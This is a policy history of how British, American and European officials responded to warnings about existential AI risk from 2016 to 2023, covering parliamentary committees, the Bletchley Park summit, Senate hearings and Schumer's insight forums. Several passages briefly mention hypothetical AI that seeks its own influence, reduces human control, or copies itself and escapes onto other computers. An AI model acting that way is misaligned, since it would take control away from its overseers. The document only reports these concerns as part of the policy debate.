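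Tania Mathias, the committee's acting chair, said in Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn* that it was "too soon" for rules covering the whole field because machines still had narrow jobs, such as recognising speech or playing Go. But she said careful scrutiny should start at once. The committee wanted a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to draw up principles for the technology, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Back to the future* (2016).

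The government replied in January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, but never set up the commission in that form. That November it instead announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose work was closer to privacy and bias than to superintelligence.

A House of Lords committee returned to the subject in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, published in April 2018. The committee concentrated on systems built for particular tasks and concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate at that stage, because existing regulators knew their own industries best. It also proposed five principles for a code of conduct, one of which was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. People worried about extinction, armed drones or fake videos could all support that principle,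 and the committee attached no test or penalty to it.

The British position then changed in September 2021, when the government wrote in its National AI Strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning general AI whose goals don't match people's. It assigned officials to assess that risk. Three months earlier, a London think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had published *Future Proof*, co-written by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, which asked ministers to prepare for extreme risks, including those from AI. The timing suggests that the report may have influenced the strategy, but it is weak evidence because the strategy's drafters had many other advisers.

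The government acted on AI risk in 2021 even though AI researchers were no more united than in 2016, which suggests that governments did not have to wait for experts to agree. Its action was limited to one sentence in the strategy and an assignment for civil servants. Most of the strategy was about skills, investment and getting businesses to use AI.

### The governors and the national security commission

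When Musk asked the US governors for early regulation in July 2017, Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, objected on the spot. Ducey said he had spent his time in office getting rid of regulations and was surprised to hear a request for new ones before anyone knew what they were dealing with. He asked what policymakers were supposed to do beyond telling innovators to slow down. Musk replied that government should first learn more, which governors could do without a new law.

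The National Governors Association produced no programme on existential risk, and states went on regulating AI product by product. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had invited companies to test self-driving cars in the state. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and Ducey suspended the company's tests there within days. He could act quickly because someone had died, the company involved was known, and he already had the power to stop its tests. Musk had offered the governors none of these, and had argued that they should act before anyone died.

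California came closest to adopting the concern about catastrophic AI risk. In August 2018 its legislature passed a resolution supporting the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 principles from the 2017 Asilomar conference. One calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. The resolution had no legal force, and legislators could support the whole list without taking a side in the disagreement between Musk and Zuckerberg over AI risk.

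The most influential official body in Washington in these years was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in the defence bill of August 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its 15 members included Horvitz, Moore and Chien, three of the four people who had answered Cruz's question about Skynet. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was then running the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy had funded, was also a member. His appointment should have helped people worried about existential risk if what they lacked was access to the right committee.

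Congress had told the commission to work out how the country could advance AI for national security. In a report of more than 700 pages, published in March 2021, the commission warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It recommended large increases in research spending, more domestic chip manufacturing and new ways to recruit technical staff. It treated safety mainly as a matter of making military systems reliable enough for commanders to trust, and it wanted the United States to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It gave no comparable attention to the risk of machines escaping human control. The commissioners could leave that risk aside without rejecting it, because their instructions focused on China.

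The same few specialists appear repeatedly. Moore, for example, spoke at the White House's Pittsburgh workshop, testified at Cruz's hearing and then joined the commission. This looks like the beginnings of what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. These experts thought other issues were more pressing, though they weren't hostile to safety and Horvitz had studied the long-term risks himself.

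A late exception was a bill that Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced in June 2022. It required the government to assess global catastrophic risks, including threats from emerging technologies, pandemics and nuclear war. Peters had been the senior Democrat at Cruz's hearing. The bill became law that December as part of a defence act, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out.

### Autonomous weapons

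AI researchers were much closer to agreement about autonomous weapons than about superintelligence. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Gizmodo reported more than 1,000 signatories, including Musk, Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. LeCun signed too. A few roboticists disagreed, notably Ronald Arkin, who thought such weapons might one day kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

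Diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons began a year before the letter. Human rights groups had launched a campaign against "killer robots" in 2013, and diplomats began discussing the weapons in Geneva in May 2014, under a United Nations convention that restricts certain conventional arms. Stuart Russell addressed the diplomats in April 2015. In December 2016 the convention's member states replaced these informal meetings with an official group of government experts. The researchers gave the campaigners technical authority, and their letter brought publicity, but neither started the talks.

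The official group first met in November 2017, after Musk and more than 100 other company founders had signed another letter. Two years later the member states endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a few military powers can block a treaty, and a review conference in December 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate one.

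In a 2016 White House report, American officials endorsed continued international discussion of autonomous weapons and wrote that agencies were preparing a single government-wide policy consistent with the laws of war. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence later opposed a global ban on the weapons, arguing that nobody could verify compliance and that Russia and China probably wouldn't keep their promises.

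A strong majority of AI researchers asked for a specific rule in a forum that already existed, but seven years of meetings produced only a list of principles. The people worried about superintelligence got even less. This suggests that agreement among experts helps put an issue on the agenda but does much less to produce a law that powerful governments dislike. If LeCun and Ng had accepted Bostrom's view in 2016, officials might well have set up a working group, but they seem less likely to have limited what American companies could build while China was announcing its plan to lead the world in AI.

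The comparison is imperfect because diplomats could apply existing humanitarian law to drones, and campaigners at the talks urged them to, but no body of law covered machines that didn't exist.

### What officials cited and what caught their attention

Little of the public dispute over AI risk appeared in the 63 federal documents Schiff reviewed. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, remedies and events they mentioned. The well-known concerns of Hawking and Musk were "hardly present".

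| Way of presenting AI | Documents that used it | Documents in which it was the most common |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

Even when officials wrote about ethics, they often valued it because it could help sales. The Commerce Department, for example, worried that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology". About 96% of the events officials cited concerned topics such as technical advances, industry and military competition, while only 4% concerned scandals, disasters or protests.

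The 96% figure should be read cautiously because Schiff grouped expert warnings with technical and military events, so a document full of Hawking quotations would have raised it. The direct observation that such warnings were scarce is therefore better evidence about the attention paid to existential risk than the percentages. Schiff also did all the labelling alone, and the sample consists mainly of executive-branch documents that the government chose to display. It leaves out hearings, lobbying and private meetings, where Musk did most of his talking to politicians.

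The table also suggests that superintelligence lost out more to innovation than to rivalry with China, though the rivalry gets most of the attention in accounts of these years. Innovation dominated 40 documents and rivalry with China only four. The categories overlap because officials often treated the two as a single goal, but the wish for growth, new products and skilled workers still seems to have filled more pages than fear of Beijing.

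Political scientists in Germany collected 1,035 statements about AI made between November 2017 and November 2019 in two German newspapers, the federal parliament and a government consultation. Technology, commerce and education were among the leading subjects in all three settings. Speakers in parliament talked most about investment and incentives, while those in the press talked more about regulation and about companies regulating themselves. After the government adopted its AI strategy in late 2018, regulation became more prominent in both parliament and the press.

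The researchers sorted every statement into one of 21 standard policy areas, such as health or labour. None covered losing control of AI, so a speech about extinction would have been filed under an area like technology. They found that economic subjects were central wherever they looked, but their results can't rule out that someone in Germany raised the risk of losing control.

In a field experiment, American state legislators engaged with stories about AI as much as with expert information. Kaylyn Schiff and Daniel Schiff ran the experiment, which is part of Daniel Schiff's dissertation, with The Future Society, an AI policy think tank. They emailed more than 7,000 legislators either a story about AI, expert information or a general message about the organisation, then recorded who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar. Stories and expert information both drew more engagement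 than the general message. Officials may have ignored warnings because they distrusted dramatic stories and wanted expert evidence, but these results give some reason to doubt it, although the experiment did not test this directly.

This counts against the idea that politicians won't look at a new risk until scientists agree about it. But clicking on a link carries no political risk, unlike voting to restrict an industry, which might lose a legislator an election. The emails also presented AI as a matter of ethics or economic competition, so the experiment can't show whether a story about extinction would have attracted interest or ridicule.

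### Doubt, growth or rivalry?

| Body | What it did about existential risk | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| White House, October 2016 | Deferred it and recommended monitoring | General AI was decades away, and the same policies suited either case |
| Senate subcommittee, November 2016 | Raised it and moved on | Witnesses saw no imminent threat |
| Commons committee, 2016 | Deferred it | Too soon for general rules |
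| US governors, from 2017 | Ignored it as a group | None, though Ducey objected that nobody knew what to regulate |
| Lords committee, 2018 | Mostly set it aside | Existing regulators could handle present systems |
| US national security commission, 2021 | Gave it almost no place | None, but Congress had asked about national security |
| British government, 2021 | Acknowledged it and assigned officials to assess it | The long-term risk was serious |

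In 2016 officials, especially in the United States, gave expert doubt as a reason for waiting. But the doubt was mostly about timing, and officials believed that experts shared it. None of these bodies wrote that it was postponing a particular measure because scientists were divided, which would be the most important evidence for the theory of delay. The sceptics still had some influence. Obama and the White House committee both made points similar to Ng's argument that it was too early to do anything useful, whether or not they got it from him.

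After 2017, officials stopped explaining why superintelligence could wait and wrote about growth, workers and China. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act also concentrated on what people used AI for. In most of these documents, nobody argued about whether economic growth mattered more than superintelligence. Superintelligence had no agency, budget or draft law behind it, so it could drop out of policy without anyone deciding to drop it.

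This silence doesn't rule out the delay view. Officials may have skipped the subject because they thought the scientists were hopelessly divided, and never said so. But the same officials wrote freely about bias and automation, on which experts also disagreed, and they had specific recommendations on both. The people most worried about superintelligence had asked for research grants and monitoring, and had largely persuaded the White House to recommend them. Hardly anyone with access to a government had asked for more until 2017. When Musk called for regulation that year, he couldn't tell Ducey what the rule should be.

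## Britain in 2023: from white paper to Bletchley Park

In March 2023 British ministers thought it too early for any new law on AI. By November they had founded an institute to test the most powerful models, and 27 other countries and the European Union had joined them in declaring that such models might cause "catastrophic" harm. Because the change took seven months and officials published papers at nearly every step, Britain is the closest thing available to a test of whether the dispute changed a government's policy.

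### The white paper

On 29 March the UK government set out its plan in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety and fairness, to the uses of AI in their own industries. Ministers hoped to later give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles, but would drop that duty if the system worked well without it. Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, wrote that legislating too early might place "undue burdens on businesses". Her department also wanted a "stronger evidence base" before it considered new laws.

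A box in the plan described a proposed central team that would track dangers no single regulator covered, and gave "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" as one example. CSER quoted one of its researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found the mention encouraging and looked forward to advising the government on the subject.

Alongside the white paper, Donelan told Parliament about a new taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. She said its purpose was to make sure that Britain "builds its capability" (Donelan, 2023, *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*). The taskforce, which ministers soon gave £100 million, was at this stage mainly an industrial project.

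### Ten weeks to a summit

| Date in 2023 | In the public dispute | In the British government |
|---|---|---|
| March | Pause letter, dated the 22nd | White paper, on the 29th |
| Early May | Hinton announces that he has left Google | |
| 24 May | | Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | |
| 7 June | | Sunak announces a summit |
| Later in June | | Ian Hogarth becomes head of the taskforce |
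| 26 October | | Sunak's speech on AI risk |
| 1–2 November | | Summit at Bletchley Park and launch of the AI Safety Institute |

On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. In a joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", defended the white paper's approach and promised that AI would improve life dramatically. The executives agreed to work with the taskforce, which would now "advance approaches to AI safety" as well as build British capability.

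Two weeks later, on a visit to Washington, Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety for the autumn. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* mentioned the previous week's extinction statement. It also contained a good deal of economic news: OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices, and the data company Palantir was making Britain its European headquarters for AI. On 12 June, Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported that Sunak wanted to position Britain as a possible home for a global regulator.

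The Lords committee that reported in 2018 had already suggested a summit in London on the ethical use of AI, to be held by the end of 2019. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, report that the three executives revived the idea of a summit when they met Sunak in May.

The choice of Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, is better evidence of the change than the press releases are. He had signed the pause letter and had written that "we are not powerless to slow down this race" to build general AI. Three months after setting up a taskforce to build British capability, the government put him in charge of it and redirected its work towards safety. It later renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, after the term for the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

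### What the order of events rules out

The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement six days after the Downing Street meeting, so its publication can't explain why the government's account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". But all three executives signed the statement and had probably seen the text by 24 May, and they could have told Sunak their views without it.

The 2021 strategy had already assigned officials to study existential risk, and the white paper included it, so neither Hinton nor the executives introduced the British government to the subject. The white paper was published a week after the date of the pause letter, too soon for the letter to have shaped such a long document. In May, the prime minister began discussing the subject himself.

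The pause letter and Hinton's departure both came before the Downing Street meeting and could have influenced it. Dragos Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, thought the letter had. In ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), he said that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the letter, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". Tudorache was promoting a rival approach to regulation, and the 2021 strategy shows that he exaggerated. But Ritchie and colleagues describe a parliamentary debate on data protection in which the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter to argue that companies should have to show their systems were safe.

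The extinction statement could also have influenced the summit, since officials referred to it when they announced the event. But the announcement came only eight days after the statement, which left little time to plan a summit and coordinate the news with a White House visit. The statement may instead have helped Sunak explain a decision he had mostly made.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out before all of this, so dates alone can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the products. In *Governance fix*, Ulnicane groups the summit with work by the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development as the first international initiatives specifically on generative AI. Several bodies were evidently responding to the same technology in the same year.

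In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) argues that the way people presented the technology also mattered. Cheung examined talk of "existential threats" after the release of the new models and concluded that the British government changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. This is the most direct academic support for the view that the warnings affected policy. However, because Cheung's approach emphasises the role of ideas, it is better suited to explaining how ministers understood ChatGPT than to estimating what they would have done without the warnings of extinction.

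Cheung is critical of the result. In an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024), Cheung pointed out that governments can justify many things in the name of "the public interest" without settling who the public is. Cheung also repeated a question from Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the industry, who asked why developers don't pause if they think their technology is so dangerous.

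### Advisers and funders

Sunak heard about the risk from people who were building the technology. Hassabis briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Matt Clifford, an investor, was one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit and vice-chaired the taskforce's advisory board. *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (Byline Times, 2023) reported that Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had raised £130 million the year before from investors including Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The American investor Reid Hoffman attended the company's board meetings, according to Clarke's *Matt Clifford* (2025).

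The Citizens, the non-profit group of journalists behind the Byline Times article, also looked into the taskforce's links with effective altruism. David Krueger, a taskforce researcher and co-author of the 2020 ARCHES report on existential safety, had received about $2.3 million from organisations connected with the movement. Another member, Paul Christiano, had advised Open Philanthropy when it made a grant to OpenAI, where he worked at the time. His new organisation, the Alignment Research Center, was a partner in the government's preparations for the summit. The journalists wrote in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) that they could not establish whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The department responsible for the taskforce did not answer their questions.

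The journalists suspected that "doomist" advice suited large companies, which could use it to keep out competitors and draw attention away from their present conduct. They documented access and possible conflicts of interest, but no instance of an adviser changing a policy to benefit a funder. They noted that Google had given about $10 million since 2016 to the Montreal research institute of Yoshua Bengio, who sat on the advisory board. But Bengio had also signed the pause letter, which Google was unlikely to have wanted, so the funding is weak evidence that he served Google's interests.

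The same facts also support a friendlier account. If a decade of grants for AI safety was going to affect policy, one would expect the recipients to advise a government once it took an interest, and in Britain they did. Ritchie and colleagues are an example. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of Dafoe's former programme at Oxford, and Anderljung led a 2023 paper proposing regulation of frontier models. Their history is detailed and useful, but it comes from people who wanted Britain to go in this direction.

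Clifford says on his website that he now leads international affairs at Anthropic. The openDemocracy article *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* also lists Sunak among the company's recruits. A later job is poor evidence of what either man was trying to do in 2023, though these appointments will confirm some readers' suspicions.

### Sunak on the sceptics

Sunak gave his fullest explanation in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He said that terrorists might use AI to help build chemical or biological weapons, and that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the extinction statement in full, then told his audience not to lose sleep over the risk and acknowledged "a real debate" in which "some experts think it will never happen at all".

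The delay view predicts this kind of remark, but Sunak gave more weight to who was worried than to whether everyone was. He went on to say that the consequences would be incredibly serious if the sceptics were wrong, and that leaders had to act when "so many of the biggest developers" were themselves giving the warning.

He did refuse to regulate. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, calling this a point of principle because his government believed in innovation. He also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Ministers had given much the same reasons in March, before Hinton left Google and before LeCun called the fears ridiculous. Months of argument among scientists seem to have changed the government's position on legislation very little.

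Sunak instead offered a way to learn more. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and proposed an international expert panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the state of the science. The panel was meant to build the kind of scientific consensus that Ng and Hinton had wanted in June.

### From the draft to the declaration

British diplomats had circulated a draft of the summit's declaration by 16 October, and Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted it for Bloomberg in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*. The final text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), is milder than the draft.

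| Subject | Draft, 16 October | Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks may arise" |
| What loss of control means | AI may "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Source of possible catastrophe | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
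| Developers with special responsibility | Those whose systems are "potentially dangerous" | Those whose systems are "potentially harmful" |

The change in the second row is the most important. The draft described Bostrom's fear, a machine that acquires power for itself. The declaration presents control as a technical problem about whether a system does what people intend, which a country could accept without believing that machines might seek power. The final text keeps the word "catastrophic" but doesn't include "extinction" or "existential".

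The declaration also covers much more than frontier models. Its signatories recognised that AI was already used in housing, employment and justice, and called fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important". But they limited their joint agenda to frontier risk and promised no binding rules. The agenda was to identify the dangers, build policies to deal with them and support research.

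On the second day, ten countries and the European Union discussed testing with the leading companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Musk's xAI among the participants. Sunak announced that governments and companies would work together to test new models before release. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he added that Bengio would chair the first scientific report and that South Korea and France would host further summits. He ended by quoting Hawking's remark that AI was likely to be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

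The AI Safety Institute opened the same day. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it made the taskforce permanent, kept Hogarth as chair and would examine models before and after release for risks ranging from bias to loss of human control. It had priority access to a new supercomputer. Ritchie and colleagues report a budget of £100 million, far more than the equivalent American or European bodies had. They also quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who was surprised that a government testing body worked as fast as a start-up. But the arrangements were voluntary, so although Sunak had complained that companies were "marking their own homework", the institute still depended on those companies for access to their models.

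### What China's attendance achieved

Some Conservative MPs wanted Sunak to leave China out. He replied in his October speech that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. According to Ritchie and colleagues, his team thought an agreement without China would mean much less, but wasn't sure Beijing would accept.

China attended the summit and signed the declaration. Ritchie and colleagues call this the first time all the leading AI nations had jointly committed to addressing global AI risk. Every country present also promised to nominate experts for Bengio's report. Getting both the American and Chinese governments to sign a warning about catastrophic harm was a diplomatic success, given that American politicians were talking about a race with China.

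China was not among the governments in the testing session, so the summit gave nobody access to Chinese models. The talks also avoided some awkward subjects. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that discussion of cyberattacks seemed to concern only criminals and other non-state groups, while many American specialists worried mainly about the Chinese state. China declined to sign the declaration at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined the summit's voluntary commitments.

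### The argument over the summit's scope

Many people outside the industry thought the summit had the wrong focus. In a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris asked, if a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, "is that not existential for him?" Most of the civil society groups in town for the event had no invitation to Bletchley Park, so they met separately at the British Library. On the right, a writer for ConservativeHome, a website about the Conservative Party, called the focus on existential risk "a waste of time" and wanted the summit to discuss jobs.

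Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, defended the scope, saying Sunak had chosen it to avoid repeating work under way elsewhere, such as in the G7. CSIS gives this some support, noting that nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, belonged to none of the three main existing forums, and that those forums mostly dealt with other aspects of AI. Two days was also too short to discuss every problem AI might cause. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill judged the aims narrow but thought the results were near the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier.

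The defence explains the agenda better than it explains the guest list. The organisers of a summit about frontier models could still have invited more people who represent workers or patients, especially as they invited so many companies. Harris's office did help to secure invitations for civil society leaders, according to an unnamed source in the ITPro Today report, and the expected guests included the researcher Deb Raji and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology.

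There is no comparable sign that LeCun or other scientific sceptics changed the guest list or the declaration. Meta, LeCun's employer, had a place at the testing session, and Nick Clegg welcomed the new institute, though he was careful to mention "current challenges" before "technology that does not yet exist". CSIS found that delegates were generally sceptical of freely available models, the issue LeCun cared about most, and that their main target was Meta's Llama 2. LeCun would have been pleased that the draft was softened, but 28 governments had to agree on the wording, and any of them could have objected to a sentence about machines seeking influence. The European Commission is unlikely to have objected, since it wanted loss of control included.

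### Which view fits Britain

Events and interests explain the timing and limits of Britain's response. Sunak acted after ChatGPT, and he wanted growth, foreign investment and a role for Britain outside the European Union. Those aims were already in the March white paper, and they are the simplest explanation for why he never proposed a law. They explain less well why a taskforce meant to build British models ended up testing other developers' models for loss of control, when Britain could have kept to its original plan.

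The evidence that the warnings brought AI risk to governments' notice is stronger for that change than for any earlier case. A signatory of the pause letter ran the taskforce, another sat on its advisory board and then chaired the international report, and Sunak quoted the extinction statement when he explained his reasons. But this evidence supports the influence of the warnings, and of the standing of the people who gave them, more than that of the public quarrel. Sunak was impressed that the developers were worried, and nothing suggests that LeCun's public disagreement made him more so.

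The British case offers little support for the view that disagreement delayed regulation. Britain set up the institute while the experts were still arguing, and ministers had ruled out early legislation before the argument reached its height. Sunak's remark about laws for something not "fully understood" could still support that view, because disagreement among scientists might lead a politician to think that nobody understands a subject. In February 2024 the government accepted that all countries would eventually want binding requirements on the most capable models, but proposed none.

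Critics who say the dispute drew attention to the wrong risks are right about the summit's agenda and about who had the easiest access to Sunak. They would need more evidence to show that people already harmed by AI lost protection as a result. In March, two months before Sunak first mentioned existential threats, ministers had already decided to leave biased hiring software to existing regulators, initially without new powers.

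## The United States and the European Union in 2023

Sam Altman testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, eight days before he and two rivals met Sunak in Downing Street. The senators had no general AI bill to consider and wanted ideas for one. In Brussels, members of the European Parliament were already amending a law that the European Commission had proposed two years earlier. They could follow the same argument among scientists and executives as the senators, and could respond to it by changing the draft law.

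### Extinction at the Senate hearing

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened the hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading a speech written by ChatGPT. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), senators spent most of the almost three-hour hearing asking about elections, jobs, privacy, copyright and children. Two raised the possibility that AI could kill everyone, but neither got much of an answer.

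Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal said was his own biggest nightmare. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticising the reliability of AI systems, pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman hadn't told the senators what was. Altman replied that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", but didn't say how. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement.

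John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to "kill all of us", and that Congress might rush into regulating something it didn't understand. He then asked what two or three rules they would make.

| Witness | Answer to Kennedy |
|---|---|
| Christina Montgomery, IBM | Define the riskiest uses, disclose training data and performance, and assess the effects on people |
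| Gary Marcus | Review safety before wide release, as with medicines; create an agency that can recall products; fund safety research |
| Sam Altman | License the most capable models, test them for dangerous abilities and have independent experts audit them |

Altman's example of a dangerous ability was a model copying itself and escaping onto other computers. He presented testing for this ability as routine product safety, though it was a test for loss of control.

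The witnesses and senators disagreed mainly about remedies, and the senators could have had much the same argument about any new industry. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself", and at first opposed a new agency. Her opposition baffled Senator Lindsey Graham, who compared AI with nuclear power stations, which nobody can build without a licence. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thought companies usually captured the agencies that were supposed to oversee them, and preferred to let injured people sue. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and its own scientists.

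The senators also heard little of the scientists' dispute. The panel included nobody like LeCun or Gebru. Marcus had signed the pause letter, but he told Hawley he had taken it "spiritually, not literally". He guessed that general AI might be 50 years away. None of the three witnesses supported a six-month halt to training. Blumenthal rejected the idea because "the world won't wait" and America's adversaries were moving ahead, and Senator Cory Booker said that nobody could enforce a pause, but neither mentioned that experts were divided.

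The senators' main reason for acting early was their experience with social media. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, recalled that the government had given online platforms breathing space and said he wasn't sure he was happy with the outcome. Blumenthal, Graham and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons made similar points. Officials in 2016 had thought it prudent to wait before acting on AI, but by 2023 senators from both parties regretted having waited on social media.

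Near the end of the hearing, Marcus said "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman said it had been appropriate to focus on current risks, but asked the senators to spend time on future ones too. At least on that day, Altman's presence didn't stop the senators from discussing present harms.

In July the same subcommittee heard a fuller case for worrying about catastrophe from Bengio, Russell and Amodei. In September Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law that combined several of the ideas from May. The law, which Congress didn't pass, would have required an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models and allowed people harmed by AI to sue.

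Stanford University's AI Index counted 181 proposed federal bills related to AI in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. The bills senators discussed in 2023 included measures on AI in political advertising, labels for synthetic content and unauthorised copies of performers' voices. The growth in bills doesn't suggest that talk of extinction had drawn attention away from present harms, but bills are easy to propose and few become law.

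### Pledges to the White House

President Biden could ask companies for voluntary commitments without Congress. On 21 July seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to test new models before release, protect them from theft and develop ways to mark synthetic content. The tests were to cover bias and whether a model could help with biological weapons, help with hacking or make copies of itself. Altman had described the last of these dangers to Kennedy.

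The voluntary commitments of 2023 were mild enough for Meta, LeCun's employer, to sign. A company could agree to test for self-replication without expecting to find it. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues argue that these commitments and the new safety institutes fell far short of politicians' talk of a turning point for humanity. Their criticism of the results is fair, though the White House had little power to demand more without a new law.

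### Schumer's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, the Democrat who led the Senate, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. In a June speech he announced a series of private "insight forums", where experts would argue in front of senators. Because the issue was so new, he said, "Opposing views will be welcome, even encouraged" (quoted by The Verge Today). According to Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023), he told legislators that their job was to listen and learn so they could turn the experts' ideas into law.

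More than 65 senators attended the first AI Insight Forum on 13 September, where they could listen but not ask questions. The 22 guests included Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman. When Schumer asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand, including Musk and Zuckerberg, who had disagreed about AI risk in 2017. But agreeing that government needed a role did not commit anyone to much. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*).

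The balance of guests varied a good deal.

| Forum | Date in 2023 | Guests | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 September | 22 | About 60% from well-known technology companies |
| Innovation | 24 October | 21 | Many investors and executives; both Marc Andreessen and Max Tegmark attended |
| Workforce | 1 November | 15 | Five from unions, four from industry, three academics, three from think tanks |
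| High-impact uses | 1 November | 16 | Seven from industry; others included academics and civil rights groups |
| Doomsday scenarios | 6 December | 17 | Worried scientists, AI companies, sceptics and critics of present harms |
| National security | 6 December | 21 | Mostly technology and defence, with two civil society groups and one union |

Miller counted 127 guests across the first seven forums, 13 of them from unions. Some guests at the forum on high-impact uses complained that two hours was too short for 16 people. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, said she had no time to raise her hand again about discrimination in banking. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued at the session that some products, such as software that judges job applicants from video, may not work for anyone.

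The doomsday forum was the closest Congress came to bringing the opposing sides of the public dispute together in one room. Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, came to warn of extreme risk, alongside staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ng, a partner from Andreessen's investment firm, and Hodan Omaar of ITIF, the think tank that had given alarmists its Luddite Award, also attended. Other guests included a representative of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the head of Data & Society, which studies technology's social effects. Only two senators besides the four hosts attended any of it.

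Schumer began by giving each guest 30 seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", their probabilities that general AI would turn out disastrously or well. Bourgon gave a double-digit figure. Russell refused, saying that doom depended on people's decisions and was not something to forecast like the weather. Several guests said zero. Russell told Miller that the guests who said zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. He may be right about who said zero, but guests from OpenAI and Anthropic also had financial interests, and their companies' leaders had signed the extinction statement.

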